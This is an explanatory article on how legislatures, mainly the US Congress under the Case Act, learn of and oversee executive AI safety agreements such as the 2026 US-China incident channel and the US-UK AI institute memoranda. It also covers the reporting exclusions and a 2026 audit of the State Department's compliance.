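# Legislative oversight of executive AI safety agreements and international research commitments

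## What executive AI safety agreements are and what powers legislatures hold

An executive AI safety agreement is a government commitment on the testing, study or risks of advanced artificial intelligence, made without first asking the legislature to vote. The other party may be a foreign government, an international body or a company that builds AI systems. Most of these agreements carry political weight but no legal force. Legislatures oversee them by finding out that they exist, obtaining the text and, where the constitution allows, delaying them, attaching conditions or stopping them.

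The United States and China made an executive AI safety agreement in September 2026 without a vote in Congress. Late on 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In the passage that The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same two commitments in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) but used the term "AI".

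The announcement settled very little about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US broadcaster Voice of America, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably need some technical staff. The deal began without a vote, but making it work may require several. In the United States, Congress would most likely have to pass a law to create a general reporting duty for companies,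 and it would have to appropriate money for the staff.

The talks began before the summit. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) traced the plan to a May meeting between the two leaders. China's commerce ministry later said that the first session took place during the September round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has done much of the talking for the American side. This matters for oversight because US law makes the Secretary of State responsible for reporting international agreements to Congress, and those reports go to the committees responsible for foreign affairs.

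Some members of Congress tried to shape the outcome of the Trump-Xi summit beforehand. On 18 September the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats publicised a letter from 29 House members in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The letter asked the administration for a "sustained and substantive" dialogue, as quoted in Anews's *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China* (2026). The following week 17 Democratic senators went further and asked for a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) adds that they proposed common rules for testing advanced systems and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. The House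 members got roughly what they had asked for, but it is hard to credit their letter because officials had been planning talks since at least July. The summit announcements contained neither common testing rules nor a pause. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve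 humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, so a legislator looking for its text would have had only the interview to rely on.

### Kinds of commitment

Three bodies appear repeatedly in AI agreements. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and took a new name in 2026, with the initials CAISSI. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, opened as an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both belong to a network of similar bodies with ten founding members. The network first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI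 Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

A *treaty* is a binding international agreement. The main AI example is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. American usage limits the term to agreements approved by two-thirds of the senators voting.

An *executive agreement* binds the United States in international law as firmly as a treaty does, but the president does not send it to the Senate as a treaty. Few executive agreements deal directly with AI. The US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement, in force since 1 January 2020, comes close. It bars both governments from demanding a company's source code, or the algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling software in the country, though regulators may still ask for them in a specific investigation or inspection. This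 restriction could matter a good deal to anyone drafting a law on access to AI systems. Japan's parliament voted on the agreement, but the US Congress did not.

Much of the joint work between AI institutes is based on *memoranda of understanding*. These are usually meant to be non-binding, though the title alone does not settle the matter. On 1 April 2024, the US Commerce Secretary and the British technology secretary signed one under which their institutes would develop common tests and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. A *summit statement* is looser still. In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm and promised to work together on the risks. The US-China announcement of September 2026 is closest to this type, although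 each country published its own account instead of a joint text.

Governments also make *testing agreements* with AI developers that let a government body examine their models, often before release. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one with the US institute in August 2024. Because the other party is an American company, not a foreign state, the rules on international agreements do not apply to these deals.

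*Joint research arrangements* pool money or staff. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Ministers and officials can set up such a fund from their existing budgets.

An *executive order* is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so strictly speaking it is not an agreement. It belongs with the others because a president can use one to create the conditions for agreements. Trump's June 2026 order, for example, set up voluntary testing of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

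### The four powers

A legislature can act on these commitments through consent, legislation, money and information.

Consent is the power to approve or reject a commitment before it takes effect. The US Senate has this power over treaties, but it covers only what the executive has to submit, which excludes nearly everything on the list above. Congress can widen that category. The Congressional Research Service briefing *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that Congress has previously barred presidents from joining certain types of agreement unless the Senate approves them or a statute authorises them.

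Legislation is the broadest power, and it works much better against binding agreements than against informal ones because the executive claims different legal authority for each. US law requires the State Department to tell Congress what authority it relied on for each agreement it reports. A Congressional Research Service review of the published answers found that the department relied most often on statutes for binding executive agreements. Congress can narrow those statutes or require its approval for agreements made under them. For non-binding instruments, including a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI, every published answer up to July 2026 cited only the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, which leaves Congress no delegated authority to withdraw.

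Congress could still legislate on the substance, for instance by forbidding an agency to share the results of model tests abroad. The president can veto such a bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The law is unsettled on how far Congress could go in forbidding the diplomatic talks themselves. The executive branch has claimed exclusive authority over diplomatic relations, and the Supreme Court decided a case involving that claim without ruling on it.

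A legislature's control of funding is a less tidy power but a harder one to avoid, because testing requires salaries and expensive computers whether or not the agreement is binding. A legislature can refuse the funds, cap them, or attach a spending rider, a condition that forbids using public money for a stated purpose. Cuts are hard to size, however, because an agreement to exchange views costs almost nothing and can run on existing staff, while a cut large enough to constrain the executive may also stop testing that the same legislators want.

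All three of these powers depend on information, because legislators cannot vote on, amend or defund an agreement they don't know about. Committees can hold hearings, demand documents and question ministers. Reporting laws go further by making disclosure a routine duty. The main American reporting law is the Case Act of 1972, which Congress widened in 2022 to cover some non-binding instruments. The act requires the executive to put the substance of oral international agreements into writing, but the Congressional Research Service found no similar explicit requirement for non-binding oral understandings, a gap that seems to apply to the Shenzhen understanding. Legislators can also ask an administration to negotiate, as they did in September 2026 in one letter to the president and another to the Secretaries of State and the Treasury, but the administration is not obliged to do so.

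### Presidents and parliaments

In a presidential system such as the American one, voters choose the executive and the legislature separately. The president can stay in office even if Congress dislikes an agreement, and Congress keeps its power over laws and budgets even if the president objects. Open conflict between them is normal, and Congress has formal tools for it, such as withholding votes, attaching riders to bills and issuing subpoenas. Most of these tools need a majority, which is one reason members of the minority party write letters instead.

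In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government holds office because a majority in the elected chamber supports it. Parliament therefore has more formal power than Congress, since it could bring down the government over a memorandum on AI, but MPs of the governing party seldom defeat their own ministers on such a matter. The government also controls most of the parliamentary timetable and proposes all the spending, and the House of Commons has not rejected one of its spending estimates for about a century. Ministers make treaties themselves, under authority inherited from the Crown, but a treaty cannot change British law without an Act of Parliament.

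British checks rely heavily on information. Ministers sit in Parliament and have to answer for their agreements there, select committees take evidence, and MPs on the government's own side can object privately before a text is final. American cabinet members do not sit in Congress, so a committee that wants one to explain an agreement has to call a hearing. But a congressional committee chair who dislikes the explanation can try to cut off funding, which a British chair has little hope of doing.

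### The case for informal agreements and the case against

The most obvious reason executives like informal instruments is speed. The Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention for about two years before any state could sign it, and each signatory then had to ratify it. By contrast, Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026, and their officials held a first session in September. AI developers release new models within months, so a commitment that takes years to make may cover models nobody uses any more.

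There are also good reasons for secrecy. An AI incident report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, and a company has little reason to hand over an unreleased model if the details will end up in a public hearing. Triolo told VOA that how long the US-China channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Memoranda are also easier to revise than treaties. Officials can amend a memorandum by exchanging letters when a test proves useless or a new risk appears, whereas a treaty amendment may require every party to return to its legislature for approval. The US government defended informal instruments on similar grounds in a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts. In the passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it praised their flexibility and "minimal procedural or other requirements"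 where legal rights and obligations are unnecessary.

Legislators answer that those procedures exist so that Congress can oversee such commitments. Congress passed the Case Act because presidents were sometimes making binding commitments without its involvement or even its knowledge. When Congress extended the act to non-binding instruments fifty years later, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee gave a similar reason, that these instruments had multiplied and Congress could see less and less of what the executive was promising on the country's behalf.

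They also object that an executive can pledge things of value that it does not wholly own, such as staff time, computing power and data about unreleased models. The planned exchange with China on testing before release is a fair example. Knowing how to test a model for dangerous abilities can overlap with knowing how to bring those abilities out. CBS News reported that Trump said in September that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". Bessent's plan to share testing practice may be consistent with that, but neither government specified in its September announcement what officials may and may not share.

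Another objection is that informal agreements may not survive a change of government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A memorandum is even easier to abandon, since a new administration can simply stop acting on it. Defenders of informal deals reply that a legislative vote does not guarantee permanence either. In 2019 Trump withdrew from the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles without asking the Senate, which had approved it.

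Some legislators who complain want the executive to promise more. The 17 senators wanted a formal agreement with far more in it than the summit produced, and a power to block agreements does not help them. Members in that position need funding or legislation that pushes an administration to negotiate, and both require votes they may not have.

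## How to tell what kind of agreement it is and which rules apply

Under the Case Act, whether an American AI arrangement must go to Congress depends on its legal force and its importance. The State Department must send Congress any arrangement that binds the United States under international law. It must also send any *qualifying non-binding instrument*, which is a non-binding arrangement that either could significantly affect US foreign policy or is one that a leader of one of the two foreign affairs committees has written to the Secretary of State about. Other arrangements stay inside the executive branch unless Congress obtains them another way.

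The State Department set out the tests in title 22, part 181 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). They apply to every federal agency, including the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI. If an official misapplies them, the arrangement keeps whatever legal force it had, but Congress may never learn of it.

### Is the agreement legally binding?

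The first thing to check is who the other party is. Only states, state agencies and intergovernmental organisations can make an international agreement with the United States, so an agreement with a private company is never one, even if the company is based abroad. On the American side, an agency's signature is enough. If CAISI signed a text with a foreign institute in its own name, that text could be an international agreement, just as one signed by the Secretary of State could.

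The parties must also intend to be legally bound under international law. The regulation's example of a document that fails this test is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 governments made political commitments on borders, security and human rights. If a text doesn't specify a governing law, the department presumes that international law applies, unless clear evidence from the negotiations shows otherwise. An arrangement governed only by US law, or only by another country's law, is not an international agreement.

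The wording usually shows whether the parties intended the agreement to be binding. Drafters of a binding text tend to write that the parties "shall" do something and that the agreement "enters into force". In a non-binding text, they tend to write that the participants "intend to" do something and that the instrument "becomes operative". These terms are good evidence, but a careless drafter can mix the two sets.

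Vague undertakings are not normally international agreements, because nobody could tell whether a party had kept them. One example in the regulation is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". But a vague undertaking can still be binding if the parties intend it to be. Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter, on cooperation for higher living standards and human rights, are about as general, yet they bind the members.

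An undertaking must also be significant enough to count as a binding agreement. Officials can disregard trivial undertakings even if they are written in legal language, but they may not exclude an arrangement because it is short-lived. The regulation's examples of arrangements that may be significant enough include large financial commitments and, more relevant to AI, continuing or substantial scientific and technical cooperation, such as exchanging information and pooling data. Most joint work between AI institutes fits that description, so being scientific does not exclude it from the binding category. Individual research grants and contracts ordinarily fall outside that category. In February, the State Department (2026) reported a Specimen Sharing Agreement with Cameroon to Congress as a binding agreement. Firm promises between two governments to share model test results could also create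 a binding agreement.

As with memoranda, whether an exchange of letters or an "agreed minute" is binding depends on its substance, not its title. A follow-up document may be a separate agreement if it turns a general promise of cooperation into specific duties, but a technical annex to a detailed umbrella agreement normally is not.

State Department lawyers, usually the Assistant Legal Adviser for Treaty Affairs, make the final decision on what kind of agreement it is and which rules apply. An agency must send them any draft that might be binding and consult the department before signing.

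### Which non-binding instruments still go to Congress?

A non-binding instrument can have a wider range of partners than an international agreement. Besides foreign governments and international organisations, the rules cover "foreign entities, including non-state actors", such as foreign companies and universities. But the instrument must carry only political or moral weight, so one that creates rights or duties under domestic or international law does not qualify. An enforceable contract with a foreign company is therefore neither an international agreement, because the company is not a state, nor a non-binding instrument, because the contract has legal force.

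For an instrument that passes, officials ask whether it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The regulation tells them to consider whether, and how far, the instrument:

- matters to relations with another country, for example because it starts a significant new policy and doesn't just continue existing work;
- affects the rights or responsibilities of US citizens, US nationals or other people in the United States;
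- affects the laws of the individual states;
- affects the budget or appropriations;
- requires changes to US law before the government can keep its commitments;
- creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation;
- interests Congress or the public.

The State Department took these factors from considerations the law's congressional sponsors had raised, as it explained in *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting* (Federal Register, 2023). It did not weight them or set a threshold. A technical instrument can qualify if it is particularly important to relations with another country, so officials cannot dismiss an AI testing protocol merely because it is about engineering.

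The agency that negotiated the instrument applies the list, and much depends on its judgment. A senior State Department official approves the monthly list for Congress, but the agencies supply the entries. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *International Commitments* (2026) that agencies need specific authorisation from the State Department before they conclude a binding agreement, but not before they conclude a non-binding instrument. When the department requests entries each month, it tells agencies to reply only if they have something to report. If the Commerce Department doesn't reply, the State Department can't tell whether Commerce signed nothing that month or signed something and judged it insignificant.

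A non-binding instrument also qualifies, however minor it is, if the chair or ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party) of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee's ranking member asked for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report the following month. A member still has to know enough to identify the instrument, and the department doesn't have to hand over a text until negotiators have finished it.

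### What the exclusions remove

The Case Act itself contains the broadest exclusion. A non-binding instrument does not qualify if officials sign it, bring it into operation or implement it under authorities that the Defense Department, the armed forces or any part of the intelligence community relies on. A letter from a committee leader cannot make it qualify. The exclusion covers only non-binding instruments, so a binding defence agreement still has to go to Congress.

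The exclusion depends on the legal authority for an instrument, regardless of its subject. For instance, the State Department reported the multilateral political understanding on responsible military use of AI, although it is entirely about armed forces. Even so, the Congressional Research Service cites legal scholars who suspect, based on empirical research, that the exclusion keeps a considerable number of instruments from Congress.

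Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the State Department will also usually not submit a non-binding instrument to Congress if it comes from the regular work of the United Nations, the G20 or a similar group and becomes public within 30 days. A technical statement by the international network of AI institutes would probably fall under this exclusion. The Bletchley Declaration is harder to classify because governments negotiated it for the first summit of its kind, which does not fit the phrase "regular work" well.

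The department takes the same approach to documents that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior US officials and their foreign counterparts, again if they become public within 30 days. It sometimes reports them anyway. The State Department's (2026) January list of non-binding instruments for Congress included a joint fact sheet from the annual ministerial talks with Australia, which seems to be the kind of document the exclusion covers. A committee leader can also override the exclusions for forums and meetings with a letter, because those exclusions limit only the significance test.

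There is one more carve-out, for routine information sharing in law enforcement, but it has little bearing on AI testing.

### Five AI agreements, step by step

The April 2024 US-UK memorandum was between two governments and covered the sort of technical cooperation that can be binding. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) is an official summary, not the signed text, but it gives a fair idea of the contents. The two countries' AI safety institutes would develop common tests, collaborate on technical research, explore staff exchanges and share information across all their activities, subject to national laws and contracts.

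Nearly all of this follows the words "intend to", and the joint testing exercise is the only promise that could be counted. The British technology secretary also described what the two sides "intend" in the statement to MPs in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The memorandum is therefore very probably non-binding. Only an unexpected clause in the full text, such as one imposing firm confidentiality duties under international law, would change that.

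It is much less certain whether the memorandum qualified for reporting. The Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented it as following through on commitments from the Bletchley summit, so an official could call it a continuation of existing policy. It was also technical, and the summary mentions no money and no change in the law. In favour of reporting, both institutes were only months old, a cabinet secretary signed for the United States, and there was plenty of public interest. The case that it qualified is stronger, but Commerce officials could have defended either answer. The exclusions would not have helped them much in arguing against reporting, because nothing in the summary points to defence or intelligence authorities, and a programme of joint work is more than the general outcome of a meeting.

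The United States signed several **Technology Prosperity Deals** in 2025. The British one, signed at Chequers on 18 September, is almost certainly non-binding. The White House's text, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, expressly creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date.

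The Technology Prosperity Deal very probably qualifies for reporting too. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, plans a working group of ministers and builds on a separate trade arrangement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. Under its AI testing provisions, CAISI and UK AISI would work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities and exchange staff. These provisions might not have qualified alone, because the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes them as strengthening and refocusing an existing partnership, which sounds like ongoing cooperation. But the State Department reports the whole instrument, so Congress would receive the AI provisions along with the nuclear ones.

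The State Department must report a qualifying instrument after it is signed and again after it becomes operative. This one becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, and officials have to judge when that has happened. Congress could have the text for a long time without knowing whether the instrument is in effect.

The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) announced two more deals in October. The American Presidency Project's archive includes the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and Korea and a "Memorandum of Cooperation" with Japan, another example of how little a title tells a reader. Both countries already had formal science and technology agreements with the United States. Donovan, a former State Department and White House science official,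 told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that the new deals were designed not to conflict with those agreements and resembled non-binding documents from earlier administrations. A committee looking at joint AI research with either country should ask which document the work is proceeding under, because that may affect whether anyone is legally bound.

**The US-China incident channel.** A promise by one government alone is not an international agreement, but under the regulation officials should check whether it is part of a larger exchange. The US and Chinese governments' separate announcements match. They don't specify how the channel would work, and nothing in them suggests an intention to be legally bound. On the public evidence, the channel is probably non-binding.

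A detailed operating protocol could change that. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their 1963 hotline through a document titled "memorandum of understanding", with an annex on the cable and radio circuits, and the United States published it in its treaty series as a binding agreement. If American and Chinese officials write down who must call whom and when, State Department lawyers should look again at whether the arrangement is binding.

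The channel passes the significance test more easily than any other agreement here. It is a new initiative with the main US rival, it concerns a risk to the whole nation, and dozens of members of Congress had written about AI talks with China in the preceding weeks. But the exclusion for senior officials' meetings may apply, because the White House published its fact sheet straight after a summit. That gives the State Department a defensible reason not to report the channel, though the Australian fact sheet shows that the department could still report it. It is hard to predict whether it will.

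A letter would remove the doubt, and Congress may already have sent one. Gregory Meeks, the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led the September letter from House Democrats to the Secretaries of State and the Treasury. The statute covers instruments that are or will be under negotiation, so Meeks could argue that the letter made any resulting text a qualifying instrument. That argument is weak because the letter urged the administration to hold talks but did not identify an instrument. A short second letter naming the channel would be safer.

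**A CAISI testing agreement with a US developer** is almost certainly neither an international agreement nor a qualifying non-binding instrument, however important the model is, because an American company is not a foreign entity. A confidentiality clause in the agreement could still limit what CAISI tells UK AISI, because the 2024 memorandum made information sharing subject to contracts.

Suppose CAISI signs the same text with Mistral AI, a French company. It still isn't an international agreement, because Mistral is not a state. But Mistral is a foreign entity, so the text could be a qualifying non-binding instrument if it creates no legal duties. It would then go to Congress if it was significant enough or if a committee leader wrote about it. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one appeals court has accepted that the president can make non-binding commitments to foreign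 companies under Article II, at least when they are consistent with the president's domestic powers.

If an agreement contains duties enforceable under US law, such as a duty of confidentiality backed by damages, the Case Act probably doesn't cover it. This is rather perverse, because Congress is entitled to see a non-binding understanding with a foreign laboratory but not a binding contract with it. Most testing agreements need some protection for trade secrets, so most could fall outside the Act. Confirming this for a particular agreement requires reading its clauses on legal effect and governing law.

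The published record shows little sign that the State Department reported any of the five. The Congressional Research Service names only one AI instrument, the military understanding, in its review of the department's reports, but it examined only a selection. None of the twelve entries on the January 2026 list has AI in its title. To check, a researcher would open the monthly reports due by the end of May 2024 for the institutes' memorandum, October 2025 for the British deal and October 2026 for the China channel. A missing entry would not prove that officials broke the law, because they may have reported late, judged the instrument insignificant or applied an exclusion.

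### When defence and intelligence agencies do the testing

The exclusion for defence and intelligence authorities matters more now because those agencies do more AI testing than before. In October 2024 President Biden directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, to develop classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks. A month later the Commerce Department's institute formed a task force with several national security agencies to test models together.

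If CAISI uses Commerce Department authorities to make a non-binding plan with UK AISI to exchange cyber test results, a committee leader can obtain the text with a letter. If the NSA makes the same plan with GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, the Case Act gives Congress no right to see it. The hardest case is one in which CAISI signs the plan but the NSA runs the tests. Officials could argue that the Act gives Congress no right to see this plan either, because the NSA "implemented" it under intelligence authorities. Under a narrower reading, only the authority for the plan itself would matter. The Code of Federal Regulations repeats the statute's wording and doesn't settle which reading is right.

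The same problem could affect the US-China channel. If its American end is in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, the administration could treat the operating procedures as excluded, and Meeks's second letter would not help.

Secrecy is a weak justification for an exclusion this broad, because the State Department already sends classified agreements to Congress in a classified annex. Defenders of the exclusion have better arguments. Armed forces and intelligence agencies make many routine arrangements with allies, some of whom might share less if they expected more people to read them. Congress's armed services and intelligence committees also have their own access to these agencies. But the foreign affairs committees hold the power to demand a non-binding text by letter, and under the exclusion their leaders would have to ask colleagues on other committees what an AI testing arrangement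 promised.

Congress could narrow the exclusion without making ordinary intelligence work reportable. For example, it could exclude only instruments that rest entirely on defence or intelligence authorities, so that a Commerce Department agreement would still have to be reported even if the NSA carried out the tests.

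## How Congress gets the text: reporting and publication under the Case Act

Congress passed the Case Act after one of its subcommittees, set up in 1969, discovered military aid and base agreements that the executive had made without telling Congress. Senator Clifford Case's bill required the Secretary of State to send Congress every international agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty, within 60 days of its taking effect. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024) cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements concluded by the United States between 1939 and 1989. Congress has asked to see executive agreements but, as Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, notes, it has mostly not tried to restrict them and has authorised many.

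The 1972 law gave Congress no right to the text of an agreement between its signing and its entry into force, which can be months or years apart, and it did not cover non-binding instruments. Congress addressed both gaps in an amendment to the annual defence bill of December 2022. The amendment, which took effect on 19 September 2023, replaced the 60-day limit with monthly reports, required an account of the legal authority for each item and shortened the deadline for publication. It also ordered the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit the State Department's compliance every three years for nine years.

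### From draft to publication

Suppose CAISI wants a binding agreement with a foreign institute to exchange the results of model tests, and the two sides hope to sign on 1 March 2027.

The Commerce Department must consult the State Department before negotiations begin. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it sends a draft or a detailed summary, the legal authority it relies on, and its plans for any money the approved budget doesn't cover. The State Department tries to finish the consultation within 30 days, and negotiators have to wait until it does. If CAISI expects to make a series of similar agreements, it can consult once about the whole class and then submit each draft at least 20 days before signing. Neither department has to show Congress the draft.

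Under the regulation, agencies are only asked to consult "as appropriate" on a non-binding memorandum, so the State Department's lawyers may not see it until after an official has signed it.

Commerce must deliver the text to the State Department by 16 March, fifteen days after signing, along with any annexes and side letters made at the same time. In an AI agreement, those attachments could contain most of the important terms, such as which models the institutes will test and who may see the results. Every agency that makes such agreements must also appoint a Chief International Agreements Officer, who is responsible for its compliance with the Act. A committee that wants to know why Commerce did not report a memorandum should ask that officer first.

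The State Department must send Congress its first report, with the agreement's text and an explanation of the legal authority for it, by the end of the calendar month after the month of signing. For an agreement signed in March, the deadline is 30 April, so Congress could wait up to 60 days if it was signed on 1 March but only 30 if it was signed on 31 March. The report goes to the party leaders in the Senate, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the two foreign affairs committees.

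If the agreement enters into force on 1 September, the State Department must send Congress a second report by 31 October. This report includes the text again only if the wording has changed, but it must describe any new law or regulation needed to carry out the agreement. The Congressional Research Service points out that the months between signing and entry into force give Congress a chance to act before the United States is bound. A non-binding memorandum often takes effect when officials sign it, so there may be no such interval, and work under it can be well under way before Congress receives the first report.

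The State Department must publish the text and the legal authority on its website within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, which is by 30 December in this example. The Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain takes effect only alongside progress on a separate trade arrangement, so its 120 days could start long after the signing in September 2025. Any delay did little harm in practice, because the White House had already released the text.

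The Act exempts five categories from publication: texts with classified or otherwise protected information, certain military arrangements, foreign aid grants, technical details of projects under an agreement already published, and texts that another official body has published. Two of these could easily apply to AI testing. A single passage containing protected information, such as a company's trade secrets, can exempt a whole text, and a testing protocol may count as a technical detail of a larger published agreement. These exemptions do not affect the reports to Congress. A neighbouring section of the US Code also requires the State Department to supply copies of its unpublished texts on request, unless they contain classified or protected information.

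### Requesting a text by letter

Only the chairs and ranking members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee can bring a non-binding instrument under the Act by writing to the Secretary of State. In June 2026 they were James Risch (chair) and Jeanne Shaheen (ranking member) in the Senate, and Brian Mast (chair) and Gregory Meeks (ranking member) in the House. This power is rare for the minority party because its ranking members can use it without a vote, a subpoena or the chair's consent.

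Once a letter arrives, the State Department's legislative affairs bureau must immediately alert the responsible agency, which has 15 days to supply the text and its legal authority. The regulation sets no separate deadline for sending the text to Congress, so a member may have to wait for the next monthly report.

The same four people can also request any document, binding or not, that implements a reported agreement or instrument, and the State Department must answer within 30 days. If CAISI and UK AISI wrote a testing plan to carry out the Technology Prosperity Deal, a committee leader could request it. The power might even cover some non-binding plans between intelligence agencies, because the exclusion for defence and intelligence authorities appears in the definition of a qualifying non-binding instrument but not in the provision on implementing documents. The State Department could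 dispute that reading. It told GAO that it had received no requests for implementing documents between October 2023 and March 2025.

The best-known letter concerns El Salvador. In March 2025 the United States began sending people it accused of belonging to a Venezuelan gang to a prison there. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and another senior official referred to an agreement in court declarations, and Rubio also mentioned it to the press. On 14 April, Shaheen (2025) wrote to Rubio quoting those remarks. She requested the text of any arrangement the officials had mentioned, and of any other made in the previous four months on deporting Venezuelans or alleged criminals to El Salvador. She stated that her letter was the "written communication" the Act requires, and reminded Rubio that he had voted for the 2022 amendment as a senator.

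Meeks and Castro repeated their own requests for information in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats in *Meeks, Castro Send Letter to Rubio Demanding Answers on El Salvador Agreement*. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its May report to Congress. According to a later letter to the administration from Murphy (2025), the department declassified and released three documents in July, and about 280 people were sent to the prison in March and April.

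It is hard to know how much Shaheen's letter sped things up. The two governments had exchanged the notes in March, so if officials had considered them significant, the State Department would have had to send them to Congress by the end of April anyway. The letter removed the option of treating them as insignificant, but it came too late for Congress to examine the arrangement before the transfers began.

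Shaheen's letter would be a good model for AI requests because it identified what she wanted by country, subject and period, without needing a document's title. A committee leader could ask for every arrangement on testing AI models that CAISI had made with a named country since a given date. Shaheen had also set a precedent in a technical field in January 2025, when she asked Rubio's predecessor for a cybersecurity memorandum with Vietnam.

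But the members who know most about CAISI cannot send such a letter. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee oversee the centre, and neither is on the list for the monthly reports. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, led the September 2026 letter in which senators asked Trump to negotiate AI guardrails with China (Meeks led a separate House letter). To obtain a CAISI memorandum under the Act, she would have to persuade one of the four foreign affairs leaders to request it in writing. That leader may agree readily, but would first have to be convinced that an obscure document about evaluation methods is worth requesting.

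### What the 2026 audit found

GAO published the first of the required audits on 23 June 2026. Its staff built a database of 311 unclassified agreements and instruments that the State Department had reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, and compared the dates each was signed and took effect with the date it was reported. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counts 88 of the 311 as non-binding.

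The State Department reported 221 of the items on time and 90 late at one or both stages. The late items were on average 2.3 monthly reporting cycles behind. An agreement concluded on 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election, should have reached Congress by the end of December. The department reported it at the end of March 2025, after a new president had taken office.

To check publication, the auditors drew a random sample of 156 items and looked for them on the State Department's website in July 2025. They estimated that three-quarters of all items had to be published. Of those, about 53 per cent had appeared online within the 120-day limit, about 33 per cent had appeared late, and about 14 per cent were missing.

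Non-binding instruments did better than binding agreements on every measure. The State Department reported 25 per cent of the non-binding instruments to Congress late, compared with 30 per cent of the binding agreements, and published about 78 per cent of them on time, compared with 38 per cent. This is encouraging for AI memoranda, but only for those that reach the department. The auditors studied what agencies had submitted and did not search for instruments that agencies had withheld, so the audit cannot show how often Congress received nothing.

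Nineteen agencies had concluded the late items. GAO interviewed seven of them, each responsible for at least three late items in the final year of the study: the State, Defense, Energy, Justice and Treasury departments, NASA, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency. The Commerce Department was not among the seven, perhaps because it sent its texts promptly or sent very few. Treasury's inclusion is more worrying because its secretary, Scott Bessent, has led much of the AI negotiation with China.

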